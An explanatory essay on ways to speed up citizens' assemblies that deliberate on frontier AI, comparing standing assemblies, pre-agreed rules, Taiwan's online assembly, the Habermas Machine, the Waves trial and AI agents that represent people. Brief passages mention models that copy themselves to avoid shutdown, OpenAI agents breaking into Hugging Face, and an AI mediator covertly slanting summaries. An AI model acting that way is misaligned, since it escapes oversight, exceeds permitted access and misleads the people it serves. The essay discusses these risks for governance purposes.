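An assembly in one country doesn't need the diplomacy that a global one does, but it still takes months, while companies release new AI models every few weeks. The Belgian panel took 137 days, slightly longer than the doubling time of METR's time horizon since 2023, so a panel on frontier AI might start by studying one generation of models and end up reporting on the next.

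How much speed matters depends on the question. A panel's view of how much risk people should accept in return for medical progress will probably still apply after several new models are released, but its view of a particular model may be out of date before the final vote. People have tried or proposed saving time by preparing earlier, recruiting faster, holding shorter discussions and giving some of the work to AI.

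### Standing assemblies

A permanent body saves preparation time because its staff, budget and rules are in place before a question comes up. East Belgium, a German-speaking region of about 80,000 people, has had one since 2019. Its Citizens' Council has 24 members who serve for 18 months. They choose subjects and convene a separate assembly of up to 50 residents for each. The regional parliament must discuss the recommendations with the members and give reasons if it rejects any.

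Brussels has a permanent climate assembly that recruits a new group of residents for each cycle. The Brussels regional parliament also forms committees of 45 residents and 15 politicians. The first examined 5G mobile networks in 2021. In Paris, 100 residents chosen by lot serve for about a year and can write bills for the city council. The council passed the residents' first bill, on homelessness, in July 2024.

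Only the Paris model keeps the same people deliberating from one subject to the next. East Belgium and Brussels recruit new members for each subject, so they avoid months of setup, but each new group still needs time to learn. A national body on the Paris model could spend its first months studying how developers train and test AI systems, then take up an urgent question within a week or two.

Longer service could also make the members less representative of the public, because the people most likely to drop out would have a year to leave instead of a few weekends. Members may come to trust one another more over that year, but companies would also know whom to lobby. Members who work with officials for months may start to share the officials' view of what is realistic. None of these bodies has tested whether experienced members judge a new subject better than first-time members do.

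### Rules agreed in advance

American stock exchanges have decided in advance what to do in a crash. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and nobody had to debate at the time whether the fall justified a pause.

Elaine Scarry argues that people handle emergencies well when they have thought about them beforehand, and an assembly could write rules for AI in advance for this reason. For example, members might agree that if two independent teams find that a model can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown, its developer may not use it to build a successor for 90 days. Parliament would vote during that time on whether to extend the ban. The members could spend months deliberating over this rule before such a model appeared. Once one did, only the testing and the vote would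 take time.

Members would also have to decide how many false alarms they could tolerate. If b is the share of models that are really dangerous, s the chance that a test catches a dangerous one, and f the chance that it wrongly flags a safe one, then

P(dangerous | alarm) = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f)

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of safe ones. Then only 32% of flagged models are dangerous. Requiring two independent teams to agree before flagging a model raises this to 81%, but the share of dangerous models missed also rises, from 10% to 19%. Both changes are smaller if the teams tend to make the same mistakes. Residents can say whether false alarms or missed dangerous models worry them more without knowing how to build the test.

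Agreeing rules in advance means deciding without the facts of the actual case. A rule about models that copy themselves would not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Developers could also train a model to stay just below a rule's threshold, and a parliament that finds a rule too costly can repeal it. A standing assembly would help with unexpected events, since its members could meet for a weekend and say whether an event is close enough to the one they had in mind for the rule to apply.

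### Taiwan's online assembly

In Taiwan, a law followed an online assembly within months. Supporters of fast deliberation often cite this case, saying that the assembly was about scam advertising and led to the law, but the connection is looser than that. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the assembly's question was how large online platforms should use AI to keep information trustworthy, and fraud was only part of it.

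The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. The organisers chose people from this group to match the population in sex, age and region. On the afternoon of March 23, 2024, 447 people joined 44 online tables of about ten, including 12 tables for people in digital jobs. The assembly followed the format of Stanford's Deliberative Polls, with short introductory videos and four topics to discuss.

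The ministry's report gives no date for the text messages, so the table's count starts at the meeting where seven experts reviewed the reading material.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Days since the expert meeting |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Experts review the reading material | 0 |
| March 23 | 447 people deliberate | 46 |
| April 17 | The ministry discusses the results with large technology companies | 71 |
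| May 9 | The cabinet approves a package of anti-fraud measures | 93 |
| July 12 | The legislature passes the fraud prevention act | 157 |
| July 31 | The act takes effect | 176 |

Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024) gives the date of the cabinet's approval, and Tseng and Yang's *The Fraud Prevention Act and the Communications Security and Surveillance Act Amendments* gives the date of the final vote. Even after July 31, platforms had to wait to learn whether they were large enough for the duties to apply, because the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) did not publish the criteria until September 16.

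This is much faster than the EU AI Act, which entered into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it, but the assembly probably deserves little of the credit. The ministry writes only that the results "correspond" to a draft law the cabinet had recently proposed, not that they caused it. Officials had promised only to use the participants' views as a reference for policy, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The moda hosts online citizens’ deliberative assembly*. The government already wanted to act against fraud, and the assembly may have made that easier by showing public support.

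The law seems to have helped. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* explains that platforms must verify who is paying for advertisements and remove fraudulent ones by strict deadlines. Taiwan News reports official figures showing that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 99% from their 2024 weekly peak by the end of June 2026. Comparing with the worst week exaggerates the fall, and officials also credit a new detection system. The figure is evidence about the law and the detection system, but very weak evidence about whether the participants deliberated well.

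The evidence on that is mixed. Participants answered an average of 4.0 questions correctly afterwards, up from 3.5. Support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83% to 56%. The share who saw positive effects of AI on daily life rose by 9 points to 76.5%, and the share who saw negative effects rose by 19 points to 35%. Participants seem to have taken in arguments on both sides, though the ministry reports no control group.

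But 85% said at the end that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for trustworthy information, and 86% said the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both statements, although only one party can bear the primary responsibility. An assembly writing joint recommendations would have had to settle this. The philosopher Reber (2025) makes the same complaint about Stanford's polls in general in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, calling them an interactive survey that gives people no chance to develop proposals together.

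Taiwan saved time by recruiting by text message and fitting the whole discussion into an afternoon. Both choices had drawbacks. Fewer than 1% of the messages got a valid reply, compared with about 7% of the Belgian letters and 10% of the Swiss ones. About 88% of participants had a college education or more, and 93% needed a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for about half. Participants also had no time between sessions to talk to their families, read more or realise that they had changed their minds, as members of a longer assembly can.

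### The Habermas Machine

Writing a text that a whole group accepts takes up much of an assembly's time. The Swiss members spent about a day on it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, trained an AI system at Google DeepMind to do this part. It is known as the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that political decisions should rest on reasoned discussion. It works as follows:

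1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
4. The program counts the predicted rankings as votes and selects the most successful drafts.
5. The people rank these drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
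6. The program drafts and selects again using the criticisms, and the people rank the revised statements and compare the new winner with the old one.

A round of deliberation takes about 15 minutes per question. The program produces a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. It combines people's rankings of the drafts rather than adding up scores, because scores would reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike a draft.

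Across the experiments, which had 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in about 56% of comparisons, a modest preference, and their views moved closer together. The team repeated the result in an online assembly that was representative of the UK population. A later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight than their share.

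The people in these groups never spoke to one another, which may have made them more candid, but Tessler and colleagues accept that the method could lose the trust and empathy that grow when people meet. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a more basic objection from Volpe, who thinks that searching for the statement with the widest approval may conflict with deliberation itself. People can endorse the same statement without understanding why anyone disagreed with them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) is more favorable to the method but calls for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence in every group.

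Tessler and colleagues also suggest how the method could serve 1,000 people. The machine would find a statement for each of 100 tables of ten people, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. If each stage took 15 minutes, the process would take 45 minutes. Nobody knows whether it would work, and Tessler and colleagues warn that large groups might end up with short, bland statements. For example, nearly everyone could approve "companies should develop AI safely", but that would not help a government decide whether to allow the next frontier model.

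A faster mediator also does little to reduce the demands on members' time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

### The Waves trial

In a €1 million project called Waves, the British think tank Demos and several partners are testing whether software can replace some of the facilitators. In its first trial, more than 1,200 residents of the London borough of Camden said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed social care. Then 41 residents, chosen by lot to reflect the local population, discussed the subject in three online sessions. By January 2026 the organisers were asking the wider public about the resulting ideas and planned to bring the 41 residents back to reach conclusions.

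A human facilitator led some of the discussions. In others, participants ran the conversation themselves while the software prompted people who had not spoken. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some of these groups sat in silence at first, though they improved with practice. Between 83% and 93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas. But several found even 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long, and quieter people still said little. Some also wished they could see each other during the audio-only discussions.

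If tables didn't need facilitators, organisers could run hundreds at once without finding and training hundreds of people. This would help a large assembly much more than a small one. Waves itself is not especially quick, because it alternates between the wider public and the smaller group over four phases. Participants have time to reflect between phases, which they did not have during Taiwan's afternoon deliberation.

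### Agents that speak for people

An AI agent could also take a person's place in the discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 746 Americans divided budgets among four priorities in AI safety. Each person tried three methods in random order. In one, an agent interviewed the person and then argued on their behalf with four other agents. In another, the person joined the discussion directly. In the third, an AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself.

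People liked speaking for themselves best, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues write that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the most favourable of their three measures of satisfaction, and the effects they report for the other two imply 58% and 40%. On fairness, the agents closed 82% of the gap.

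"Direct discussion" here meant talking to four AI agents that played imaginary people, so the experiment did not compare agents with a real assembly. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer to use an agent or talk with other humans.

The agents save members time and could discuss dozens of questions in the time an assembly needs for one. But the members are not there to hear an argument and reconsider. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points when agents spoke for them, slightly less than the 15.4 when they took part directly. Some of the change under both methods may be inconsistency, since few people divide a budget exactly the same way twice.

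Agents may also agree too easily. When the researchers first asked agents representing simulated people to write rules on AI swarms (large groups of agents working together), every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. The team then switched to budgets for this reason, since more money for one priority means less for another. Quick agreement between agents is poor evidence that the people they represent would agree.

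In nearly 6,000 further simulated discussions, the team measured each person's influence as the similarity between the budget p that the person wanted and the budget g that the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − ½ · Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and got four equal shares would score 80. People scored higher if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and if their agent spoke later. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude had the most influence. Anyone who learned these tricks could gain more than an equal say, and 80% of the human participants were at least moderately worried about such manipulation. Organisers could limit message length and rotate the speaking order, but they would also have to give everyone the same model.

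### Using AI in a debate about AI

All these uses of AI have an added problem when the subject is AI. Google DeepMind, one of the companies whose pace an assembly would be judging, developed the Habermas Machine and employs most of the team behind the pluralistic agents. An AI mediator could slant the result without stating anything false, for example by leaving an objection out of a summary, and members who saw only the summary might never notice.

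Recent experiments give a clearer idea of how much a slanted AI could sway people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people discuss British policy questions in writing with either an AI or a human persuader (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The AI moved its partners' agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity.

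The AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been training against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner's claims were inaccurate.

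Speed makes AI both useful and risky for an assembly. Slowing the AI down would remove its advantage in persuasion, but would also give up much of the time it saves. Even when slowed, the AI was as persuasive as an expert debater.

Another weakness of fast procedures is that an assembly voting on the same afternoon would record opinions when the effect of persuasion is strongest. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. Asking members to confirm their vote a few weeks later would be a sensible check, although it would use up some of the time saved.

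Unlike a mediator, the AI in these experiments was instructed to persuade. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that bias in the Habermas Machine's statements had shifted participants' beliefs. That is reassuring about ordinary political questions, but a developer has much more at stake when people are deciding whether it may train its next model.

Modest uses of AI are probably the safest. McKinney's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Citizens' Assemblies* identifies eleven ways to use AI in an assembly and advises caution. Reber prefers tools that translate, summarise and help people express their proposals. Translation and transcripts save time, and members can check them fairly easily. Summaries need more care. Organisers could ask models from several companies to summarise the same discussion and let members correct the results. They could also give half the tables, chosen at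 random, a human facilitator and no AI. If the two halves reached different conclusions about AI, the organisers would have reason to investigate before sending anything to parliament.

| Format | Duration | Number of people | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian panel, 2024, for comparison | 137 days, with six days of meetings | 60 | Published reasons and objections; changes in attitude but no control group |
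| Standing assembly, Paris | Members serve about a year | 100 | The city council passed its first bill; no test of whether experience improves judgement |
| Standing council, East Belgium | Members serve 18 months, with a separate assembly for each subject | 24, plus up to 50 per assembly | Parliament must give reasons for refusals; no comparison with one-off assemblies |
| Rules agreed in advance | Perhaps months beforehand, then only testing and a vote | Any number | Stock exchanges use them; apparently no trial by an assembly on AI |
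| Taiwan's online assembly, 2024 | One afternoon, 46 days after the expert meeting | 447 | Small gain in knowledge, contradictory answers on responsibility, highly educated participants |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | About 15 minutes per question | Up to 5 per group, 5,734 in all | Modest preference over human mediators; views converged, but members never spoke to one another |
| Waves trial, Camden | Three online sessions within a process of four phases | More than 1,200, then 41 | 83–93% felt able to contribute; silences without a facilitator |
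| Pluralistic agents, 2026 | A short interview, then an automated discussion | 746, each grouped with simulated people | Better liked than a single AI but less than speaking for oneself; slightly smaller changes of view |
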